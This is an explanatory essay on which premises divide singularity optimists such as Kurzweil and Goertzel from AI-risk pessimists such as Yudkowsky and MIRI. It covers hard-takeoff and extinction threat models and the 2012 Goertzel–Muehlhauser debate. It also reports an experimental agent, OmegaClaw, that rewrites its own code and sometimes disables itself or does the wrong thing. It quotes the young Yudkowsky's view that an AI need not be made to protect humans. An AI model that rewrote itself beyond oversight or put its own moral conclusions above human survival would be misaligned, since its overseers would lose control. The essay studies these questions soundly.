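# Which premises divide singularity optimists from AI-risk pessimists

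## The two groups and what they disagree about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can keep up. The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the word in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took it up in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began to use it to describe the present. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the singularity had begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills".

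People who took the idea seriously long before that never agreed on how it would end. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil told an MIT audience that people will have fully merged with AI by 2045 and that their intelligence will then expand a millionfold. Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he expects AGI around 2029 and thinks people can raise it to be good. His title criticizes a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect the same technology to kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2003 that such machines might become unstoppable, and now compares building them to risky surgery on a patient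 who will die without it.

Both groups expect superhuman machines to remake the world. Unfamiliarity with each other's arguments can't explain their disagreement, since Goertzel was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute. If they start from nearly the same picture of the future and reach opposite conclusions, they must disagree about the premises that lead from one to the other.

### The basic terms

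"Singularity" has never had one fixed meaning. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the people who use it into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates, along curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's school holds that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do, so prediction fails once they exist. The school of the mathematician I. J. Good, to which Yudkowsky belongs, holds that minds able to improve intelligence will set off a feedback loop. These ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, past trends can't be used to predict the year 2099 if those trends stop holding once machines become smarter than us.

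Optimists and pessimists both believe that superintelligence is near, that AI will speed up its own improvement, and that superior intelligence brings great power over the world. Together, these three claims make up "the shared forecast."

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the standard definition of superintelligence: a mind far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to social skills. Deep Blue doesn't meet this definition because it was good only at chess. Corporations don't meet it either, because although they can do things no single person could, they do badly in many fields and aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect.

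Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. How far this goes depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next one. Yudkowsky expressed this as a single number, *k*, in an interview with the science journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose an AI improves itself, and the improved AI can then find a further improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays at 0.5, each round gains half as much as the round before, and the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If *k* stays at 1.5, the tenth round after the first brings a gain about 58 times the size of the first. Good called the runaway case an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky calls the other case a fizzle. In reality *k* would hardly stay constant, but an explosion only needs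 it to stay above 1 for long enough to reach superintelligence. The loop can also include hardware. The research group Forethought adds AI-driven improvements in chip technology and in chip production, and expects chip production to be the slowest part of the loop because it requires building factories.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Bostrom described the problem in 2003, before it had that name. He argued that the designers of a superintelligence would choose its original motivations, and that they had to choose correctly beforehand because they might be unable to stop it afterwards. Altman raises the further difficulty of whose wishes should count, asking "aligned to whose values?" in a remark reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about the more basic question of whether a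 superintelligence would have goals that any of us could accept.

### Optimists, pessimists and forecast sceptics

Optimists here are people who accept the shared forecast and expect the result to be good for humanity by default or with ordinary effort. Kurzweil is the clearest case. In the MIT lecture he called the threats from AI real, said that people were already taking them seriously, and concluded that "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks". Goertzel asks for more work. He wants AI systems designed for self-reflection, ownership spread over thousands or millions of people, and early applications in education, healthcare and science. But people already know how to attempt these things, and he is attempting them.

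Pessimists accept the shared forecast and expect catastrophe unless people do something exceptional. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. MIRI's researchers said they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. To prevent extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

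Forecast sceptics doubt the shared forecast itself, and they belong to neither group. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away, and reprints a review of Kurzweil's book that he wrote in 2005. (The comparison was easier to make in 2005. Quiggin renewed it in the same month that OpenAI, as Kahn reports, put online 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics.)

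Forecast sceptics should be counted separately from optimists, even though both would give much the same answers to a survey about the danger alone. Neither Quiggin, a sceptic, nor Kurzweil, an optimist, expects AI to kill everyone, but their reasons are unrelated. Kurzweil thinks superintelligence is coming and will be good for us. Someone who thinks it isn't coming may have no opinion on whether it would be good, and might become either an optimist or a pessimist if the forecast came true. Evidence of fast progress should worry such a sceptic, or at least get their attention, but it isn't evidence against Kurzweil, who predicted it.

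A recent conversation shows that when advanced AI will arrive and how it would treat people are separate questions. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagreed mainly about timing. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel then names a separate crux (a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion), which is how well future AIs would treat people and whether it means much that current AIs are mostly pretty nice. Optimists and pessimists divide over this second question, which would remain open even if Erdil accepted Kokotajlo's dates.

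### How sharp the line is

Goertzel concedes that nobody can know for certain that AGI won't lead to human extinction, but he objects to the step from "it might" to "it almost certainly will". Altman called the singularity "hugely positive, awesome for the world" in one 2026 interview. In another, he said it made him nervous to hear that people thought they had sufficiently solved alignment.

Among the pessimists, Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes "can be made good", given hard work that the key people may have no immediate incentive to do. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares even seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. So most optimists admit a serious risk, while most pessimists expect enormous benefits if somebody solves the problem first. Some critics don't separate the two groups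 at all. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, for example, Torres (2026) puts Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Soares in a single movement.

Bostrom is hard to place in either group. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* calls him a "fretful optimist". Haggstrom, who is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 before an AI catastrophe, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

The calculation at the start of that paper explains some of the confusion. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everybody. Launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds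 40 if *x* is below about 97%.

By this calculation, a person could think catastrophe nine times as likely as success and still want to go ahead. The calculation is open to dispute. It counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations, and once Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best choice in the model is often to wait a few years. Still, it shows that people's recommendations can be a poor guide to their expectations. The definitions of optimist and pessimist above are based on expectations, so someone who gives doom a 90% chance and still votes to launch is a pessimist, though one unusually willing to take risks.

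### When a premise divides the two groups

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree about a great many things, and most of them don't matter for this purpose. A premise divides the two groups if it passes both parts of a test:

1. One group asserts the premise and the other denies it.
2. Swapping the premise, with every other belief held fixed, would change the conclusion.

Suppose two neighbours both expect a storm tonight. One expects the old oak between their gardens to stand, and the other expects it to fall on the shed. They disagree about whether the roots are rotten and whether the tree is eighty or a hundred years old. The roots divide them, because if the calm neighbour became convinced that the roots were rotten, and nothing else changed, he would start moving his lawnmower out of the shed. The tree's age doesn't divide them, because settling it wouldn't change what either of them expects.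 The storm matters a great deal, but they agree about it. A third neighbour, the forecast sceptic, is calm because she thinks the storm will miss the town, so her calm doesn't show whether she thinks the roots are rotten.

A surprising number of stated disagreements fail the test. When Horgan asked how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky gave a long list. He said that Moore's Law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, that the first strong AIs probably won't rest on discoveries from neuroscience, and that the world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. If he changed his mind on all three, he would still expect disaster, perhaps on a different date. He also said that outcomes are "not good by default", but this fails the test because it is the conclusion we are trying to explain. His doubt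 that humans merging with machines will produce the first superhuman minds is the item on the list with the best claim to divide the groups.

The two groups' points of agreement are just as easy to overlook. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Muehlhauser debated Goertzel on behalf of the institute, and the two began by listing beliefs they shared.

The result of the swap can depend on whose beliefs it starts from. The pessimists' argument depends on several things going wrong together, so changing one of their premises may be enough to overturn their conclusion. Optimists often have more than one reason not to worry. If Goertzel stopped believing that intelligence and good values tend to go together, he could still hope that careful upbringing and wide ownership of AI would lead to a good outcome. It seems fair to count a premise as dividing the groups if the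 swap changes either group's conclusion.

Yudkowsky told Horgan about conceivable worlds in which all of MIRI's worry would be needless. In one, there is no intelligence explosion and no superintelligence, as forecast sceptics expect. In another, the tricks that engineers learn for controlling weak AIs also work pretty well on strong ones. In a third, moral internalism is true, which he takes to mean that every sufficiently advanced AI is bound to be nice. Even if both sides accept the forecast of superintelligence, he and the optimists still disagree about the last two.

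### The four disputed premises

Four premises look as though they pass:

1. In practice, more intelligent minds tend to have better goals. (Optimists such as Goertzel assert this, and pessimists deny it.)
2. A future shaped by values that leave out or distort even a small part of human values would lose nearly everything of worth. (Pessimists assert this.)
3. AI abilities will grow without sudden jumps, so that the failures of weaker systems give usable warning about stronger ones. (Optimists lean on this.)
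4. People will join their minds with AI soon enough, and closely enough, to share in its power. (Kurzweil asserts this, and Yudkowsky doubts it.)

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. The link between intelligence and goals is partly a philosophical question, but philosophy may not resolve much of it, because Goertzel already grants that any degree of intelligence could in theory be paired with an arbitrarily stupid set of values. His claim is about the minds that people will actually build. He supports it by pointing to mammals, which he thinks are both cleverer and kinder than reptiles, and to language models, whose behaviour responds to training. Experiments on trained models can test this claim better than philosophy can.

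The premise about slightly wrong values depends much more on argument, because nobody can test it directly without risking the actual future. Experiments can help with the narrower question of how closely a trained model's values resemble the ones its makers intended.

Measurements of progress are evidence about whether AI abilities will jump. MIRI points to the game of Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Measurements can show whether that was a jump or a steady climb through the narrow range of human skill. Showing whether safety methods that worked on one generation of systems still worked on the next requires a different kind of record.

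Whether humans can merge with AI is first an engineering question. Kurzweil expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. Yudkowsky compares this to upgrading a horse to keep up with cars. A century after the first cars, people could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. We should be able to judge which of them is closer to right from the state of brain interfaces and how fast they are improving compared with AI.

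The four premises may not be what makes people optimistic or pessimistic. Someone might be cheerful by temperament and adopt the arguments later. Surveys and structured debates can check for this by asking people on both sides what they believe about each premise and seeing whether those who change their minds about one also change their forecast of the outcome.

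## A debate and a change of mind among people with the same forecast

Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel held a written debate from January to May 2012. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Goertzel chaired an AGI company, Novamente, and was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund. Both men expected a singularity but disagreed about what it would do to us, so their debate is a good place to look for the premise that divides optimists from pessimists.

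Muehlhauser opened with six points on which he thought they agreed:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course in general, because powerful technologies can destroy us, people are often stupid, and we probably won't choose to halt technological progress.
4. AGI is likely this century.
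5. AGI will completely transform the world, whether it takes off slowly or fast. It might end humanity, but if people do it wisely it could be the best thing that ever happens to us.
6. Getting good results from AGI will take careful effort.

Goertzel, the optimist, objected to none of these, so he accepted that AGI could end humanity and that avoiding this would take work. Muehlhauser, speaking for the pessimists, accepted that AGI could be wonderful and even that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, an idea most readers would attribute to Kurzweil.

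Muehlhauser suspected that the real disagreement was about how to reason. He regarded probability theory and decision theory as the ideal that every good reasoner approximates. Goertzel considered them useful tools, but pointed out that the proofs of their correctness assume far more computing power than any real mind has. They spent most of January on this, and Goertzel mentioned that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. The two men had very different standards of evidence, but it's hard to see how swapping their methods would change either man's forecast about AI. Goertzel already used probability theory inside OpenCog, and no one can work out from probability theory alone how an AGI will treat people.

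### The Scary Idea

In March Muehlhauser tried something more concrete. He and his colleague Anna Salamon had written a paper called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", and he asked Goertzel which of its claims he most confidently rejected. The paper had three core claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
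3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Goertzel accepted all three claims. He called them "plain vanilla Singularitarianism" and complained that the paper left out everything that set the institute apart from himself, Kurzweil and Vinge. The claim about destruction was only that an explosion "could" destroy everything, which he found almost too obvious to state. He said people from the institute had told him something far more extreme in conversation.

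He had already given the extreme version a name. In a 2010 blog post that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished, he called it the Scary Idea: the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He couldn't find a clear argument for it anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he built one himself out of discussions and scattered texts. Here it is as a numbered argument, with his verdict on each step:

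1. If someone picked a mind at random from all possible minds, it would very probably not be friendly to humans. (*Reasonably plausible*, though he wasn't convinced.)
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and would probably soon diverge into something with little or no respect for ours. (*Doubted.* Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so he thought them fairly robust.)
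3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it. (*Not accepted.* He thought it possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and expected the road to that point to be fairly gradual.)
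4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist. (*Not accepted.* He had no strong sense of the probability, and expected to learn it from experiments on early AGIs.)
5. Therefore, anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably friendly design will probably kill everybody. (*Rejected.*)

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense if you accept the premises. He leaned against the claim that human value is fragile, but on hard takeoffs and their results he only declined to say that the bad case was likely. That is enough to reject the conclusion that extinction is highly likely, because every step would have to be highly likely too. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 60% chance that it then kills everyone, would reject the Scary Idea while still putting the chance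 of extinction by this route at 36%. Goertzel gave no numbers like these, but we can infer less from his rejection of the Scary Idea about how much danger he saw than its tone suggests.

The step about random minds probably deserved the least attention, though it got the most. Goertzel recalled that Salamon gave a guest lecture in 2010 in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. She defended the Scary Idea by saying that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that he wanted to build one with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then retreated to saying that the risk was at least not zero. He had been through much the same exchange with several others at the institute, including Yudkowsky.

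Goertzel's answer to Salamon, that engineers would aim at humanity rather than pick minds at random, is a good one, but it only helps if landing near human values is good enough. One reader who commented under the dialogue found it strange that anyone called the argument unwritten, and set it out without relying on random minds. In this version, a hard takeoff makes the AI enormously powerful, and its goals become fixed once it understands its own workings. The results are horrible unless those goals include every value that matters to humans, and an AI has little chance of arriving at human values by itself. Goertzel's doubt that values are fragile applies to this version but his point about random minds doesn't, so the fragility of values looks more like a crux than the step they kept arguing about.

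Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last. He said publicly that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalise the argument and write up whatever he then believed. This was a real concession in 2012, but it concerned what had been published, and an argument can be sound before anyone writes it down. MIRI has since set out its case at length.

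### Plans that depend on the disputed steps

In the text that IEET republished, Goertzel pointed out that if the Scary Idea is true, nobody should work on practical AGI until someone has found a provably safe design. He wanted researchers to do nearly the reverse, building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and studying their ethics along with their cognition. These experiments would lead to a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that watched over people and stopped dangerous technologies.

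He recognized that his plan would fail if a robot maid could rapidly rewrite itself into something lethal, because no researchers would survive to study the results. The plan therefore depends on the premise that abilities will grow without sudden jumps, at least until researchers have learned enough from the toddlers.

Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was possible. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a mathematically precise goal. He offered this as a reason to proceed with the experiments. But someone who accepted both the Scary Idea and Goertzel's doubt would conclude that people shouldn't build AGI at all, which is close to the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares now want.

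He also thought delay would do harm, because advanced AGI could cure diseases that kill people every day. Commenters had told him that building AGI without being certain it was safe was like committing the Holocaust. He replied that refusing to build it because of speculative worries was closer to "killing my grandma".

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel went on to argue about whether a superintelligence would keep a stupid goal and whether very different final goals would lead it to the same intermediate goals. Neither conceded much. In May, Muehlhauser decided that they had reached diminishing returns and let Goertzel have the last word.

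Goertzel wrote that he and the institute both held strong intuitions but could prove only weak claims: "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition." The institute felt that AGI would kill everyone, but its arguments established only that AGI might plausibly do so. Goertzel felt that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally defend only the claim that both were plausible.

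He added that a rough intuition is usually enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. So even when their grounds are equally shaky, the pessimist has to persuade everyone while the optimist can go ahead and build.

### What Goertzel kept and what he changed

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel described his old post as having "largely the same upshot". The two pieces do mostly agree, including in their answer about random minds, but he has become more certain that intelligence and values are linked. In 2010 he thought intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that would discourage a mind from squashing others, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. By 2025 he believed language models had shown that the link exists.

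He also worries more about the years just before superintelligence. If automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, he expects terrorism and crackdowns in countries that can't afford to support the unemployed. An early AGI developed in those conditions might learn the wrong lessons. He is also concerned that fear of AGI could drive the work underground or leave a small elite in control.

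In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira, 2026), Goertzel debated Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, who took the pessimist's side. Goertzel readily agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that even buggy code with access to a major power's weapons might do it. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent", because he thought pi was a nice number.

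On takeoff speed, he now sounds much more like the people he argued with in 2010. He expects an AGI's abilities to increase massively within six to twelve months of its reaching human level. He could imagine this taking only a week, but thinks a sensible AGI might be cautious about rewriting itself. He says he had long leaned toward a fast takeoff after human level, and his 2010 post allowed for one, but he wouldn't put odds on it there. Six to twelve months would leave little time to study a toddler-like AGI, agree on a theory and consult humanity.

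Most of the learning would therefore have to happen before AGI arrives, and some of it has begun. Goertzel's team has built an experimental agent called OmegaClaw, which can rewrite its own code while a user is talking to it. Sometimes it disables itself, or misunderstands what the user wants and does the wrong thing. The team first let the agent modify itself directly, then had it test each change on a copy. This is the sort of practical lesson Goertzel hoped for in 2010. But these systems are too weak to do much harm, so their failures don't show whether the same precautions would work in a system capable of serious harm.

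Goertzel had a mathematical argument, which he called reasonably rigorous, that an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. His most important admission was that he hadn't yet "quite managed" to show that a nasty AGI would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent. He also couldn't extend his result about stable goals to systems that are only barely as intelligent as people.

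Goertzel's optimism depends on the goals the AGI starts with. He compares the problem to raising children and thinks it is no harder than other major feats of engineering, provided the builders make compassion a central goal from the beginning. He also thinks the mainstream AI industry isn't doing this. When Shapira described a company with no selfish motive and no particular values, which only wanted to push AI past the threshold of superintelligence, Goertzel said this would not make him very happy.

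Shapira then imagined a dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel would turn it up, because he thinks his own group will get there first anyway. But by his own account his projects need much more computing power than they have, and he doesn't aim to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. If he came to think that a company with the wrong priorities would win, it's unclear whether he could remain an optimist on his own premises. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't change their forecast, because they expect everyone to die whoever builds superhuman AI.

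### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Goertzel changed his mind on some points over sixteen years but never changed sides. Yudkowsky changed sides while continuing to believe that superintelligence was coming.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message he posted at 17, announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity", with an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had already read a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written two years after *Sites*, he recalled that when he reached Vinge's sentence about human history arriving at a singularity, he thought first that Vinge was right and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out the technologies and resources needed to get there and proposed an institution to do it.

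In 2008 he looked back on this period in a series of autobiographical posts. *Raised in Technophilia* describes a childhood in which scientists and engineers were the good guys and people who worried about new technology were the bad guys. Around 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would be easy to defend against. He thought this was foolish, and while arguing about it he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He still wanted to develop AI at full speed, but now his reason was that it should arrive before nanotechnology. This is what Goertzel meant about intuition and reason, because he had used the new danger to support a conclusion he already held.

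Yudkowsky was so sure about AI because of what he believed about morality. He argued about this with Bostrom by email in December 1998 (Yudkowsky, 1998). Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are wicked, and that a mind that recognises what is good may still not be motivated to do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives that placed a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He thought an AI should look for the correct answers to moral questions, whatever they turned out to be, and that making sure it was kind to humans would be "as immoral as torturing little children to death".

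The young Yudkowsky was therefore an unusual optimist. He expected superintelligence to do what was right but would not insist that this had to include keeping us alive, whereas Kurzweil and Goertzel both expect an outcome that is good for people.

The email also shows that he already feared badly specified values. He warned that if designers told an AI to value human survival but got the definition of "human" slightly wrong, people might live for an unimaginable number of years, endlessly screaming, forbidden to upload their minds or even to relieve their own boredom. Any error in the original values, he thought, would either cancel out or amplify. So ten years before his memoirs, while still in a hurry to build AI, he held something close to the premise that slightly wrong values lead to disaster. This didn't frighten him away from AI because he thought the AI would find the right values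 without anyone specifying them.

Bostrom's objection seems decisive in hindsight, but it didn't change Yudkowsky's mind. By his own account, a much smaller thought did. *That Tiny Note of Discord* tells how it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a backup plan in case superintelligences didn't derive their own motives from pure logic, so he tried to work out how programmers could write a morality into an AI. He says that his reasons for starting hardly mattered, and that working on the details gradually made morality less mysterious to him. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* names his earlier "mysterious view of morality" as the embarrassing error.

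*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* soon described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, though Yudkowsky still thought of them as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* places the final break some time after 2002, when he was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced the future into particular outcomes without any mind behind it. This gave him a third example of something that produces unlikely outcomes, alongside human intelligence and natural selection, and he generalised from the three. He began to think of intelligence as an engine that steers the future toward whatever goal someone puts into it. He realised that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

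| Belief | Late 1990s | By 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful | Yes | Yes |
| We should build it as fast as possible | Yes | No |
| It would work out what is right and do it | Yes | No |
| People should give it particular values | No | Yes |
| Mistakes in those values could be disastrous | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky's change of mind is about as close as a real life can come to a test of changing one premise while holding the rest fixed. He kept his forecast and his fear of mistakes in specified values, but stopped believing that a superintelligence would correct such mistakes itself. The same beliefs that had made him hurry then gave him reason to be afraid. However, the belief he dropped was stronger than Goertzel's. Yudkowsky had thought that any superintelligence would discover true morality and obey it, while Goertzel thinks that intelligence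 and good values tend to go together in the minds people will actually build. Yudkowsky's change of mind does not refute this weaker claim.

The swap wasn't entirely clear-cut either, and we know much of it only from Yudkowsky's own account, written years later with a lesson in mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he isn't sure of the order or year of events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A commenter under the post thought the change happened about a year earlier. The 1998 email confirms the main point, but in it Yudkowsky is less confident than the "Eliezer1997" of his memoirs. He hopes and prays that an AI would converge on the correct answers, and says he has no idea where it would end up otherwise.

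Yudkowsky may also have gone through a stage in between. Goertzel told Shapira that in the days of their early mailing lists, Yudkowsky worried less about extinction because he thought that he alone knew how to build a good superintelligence. This is an opponent's memory from more than twenty years ago, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily, but it fits the dates. The view Goertzel attributes to Yudkowsky is also fairly close to Goertzel's own position in 2026.

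One man's history can show that a premise can move someone from hope to fear without changing their forecast, but not how often this happens. Most pessimists may never have been optimists, or other people may have moved from fear to hope without writing about it.

### Yudkowsky's quarrel with Kurzweil

In June 2002, when Yudkowsky was partway through this change, Goertzel suggested to him that Kurzweil was trying to nudge the singularity in a better direction by helping people understand it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil wasn't trying to nudge it. Whenever Yudkowsky had raised the idea of influencing the singularity, he said, Kurzweil had responded with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil wanted above all to persuade audiences that the singularity was inevitable. Kurzweil therefore had to resist the idea that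 people could improve the chances of a good singularity, which implies that it might go badly, and the idea that they could bring it sooner, which implies that it depends on what they do.

Two of Kurzweil's remarks also baffled Yudkowsky. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029, but then said the singularity wouldn't begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that they were another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course.

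We have only Yudkowsky's side of these conversations, and Kurzweil has since spoken of AI's threats as real, which makes the message more reliable as evidence about Yudkowsky than about Kurzweil. One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that Kurzweil wasn't using his money to *accelerate* the singularity. So in mid-2002, Yudkowsky still thought that sooner was better, even though he had started designing friendly AI and was no longer confident that every superintelligence would be good.

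The complaint about Kurzweil's curves doesn't separate optimists from pessimists, because Goertzel shares it. He told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI but thought Kurzweil had underestimated how fast things would move after that, since he put the singularity in 2045.

Yudkowsky returned to the curves years later, when he listed for Horgan his differences from Kurzweil. He said it was "just plain weird" to draw a Moore's Law graph past the point where it predicts smarter-than-human AI. He doubted that nanotechnology, information technology and biology would converge, or that it would be desirable if they did. He had stopped using the word "singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings. The only threshold he cared about was the point where AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he knew of no graph that showed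 how near it was.

By then his complaint about steering had also grown stronger. In 2002 he had objected that Kurzweil left no room for anyone to influence the outcome. Now he said it was false to tell people that they were on a default path to wonderful times. Kurzweil can't settle that question with a graph of computing power per dollar, which may help predict roughly when machines will match the brain but not what they will want. His confidence must rest on something else, most likely his belief that the machines will be joined to us, which Yudkowsky doubts will happen in time.

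## The shared premises: soon, self-improving and powerful

Optimists and pessimists both claim, sometimes in nearly the same words, that superintelligence is near, that AI will speed up its own improvement, and that superior intelligence brings great power over the world. Kurzweil's graph bears on only the first claim. The two groups often have different reasons for their beliefs, so evidence that weakens one group's belief may not weaken the other's.

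### When it arrives

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil stood by his dates of 2029 for a machine that can do anything a person can and 2045 for the singularity. Asked why he had been right when other experts expected a wait of a century, he pointed to a graph of how much computing a dollar buys. The amount rises from 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 to 135 billion today, forming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second and used the graph to find the year.

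The 2045 date takes more steps. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs them from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶, so the world will be adding one humanity's worth of computing every year.
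4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ by itself, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. That is a big enough change to count as a singularity.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion humanities rather than one. A threshold of one would put the singularity in the early 2030s. The arithmetic also covers only hardware. For software, Kurzweil relied on brain science. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he expected scientists to finish reverse-engineering the human brain by 2029. Today's language models weren't developed that way, so even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, the software half of his argument will have been wrong.

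Yudkowsky and Soares give no date. On their book's website, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they argue that it can be easy to see that a technology is coming and still impossible to know when. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Forecasters have done badly on AI. In 2021, those on the site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049, and two years later they expected it in 2033. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act now, because nobody knows how much more warning they will get.

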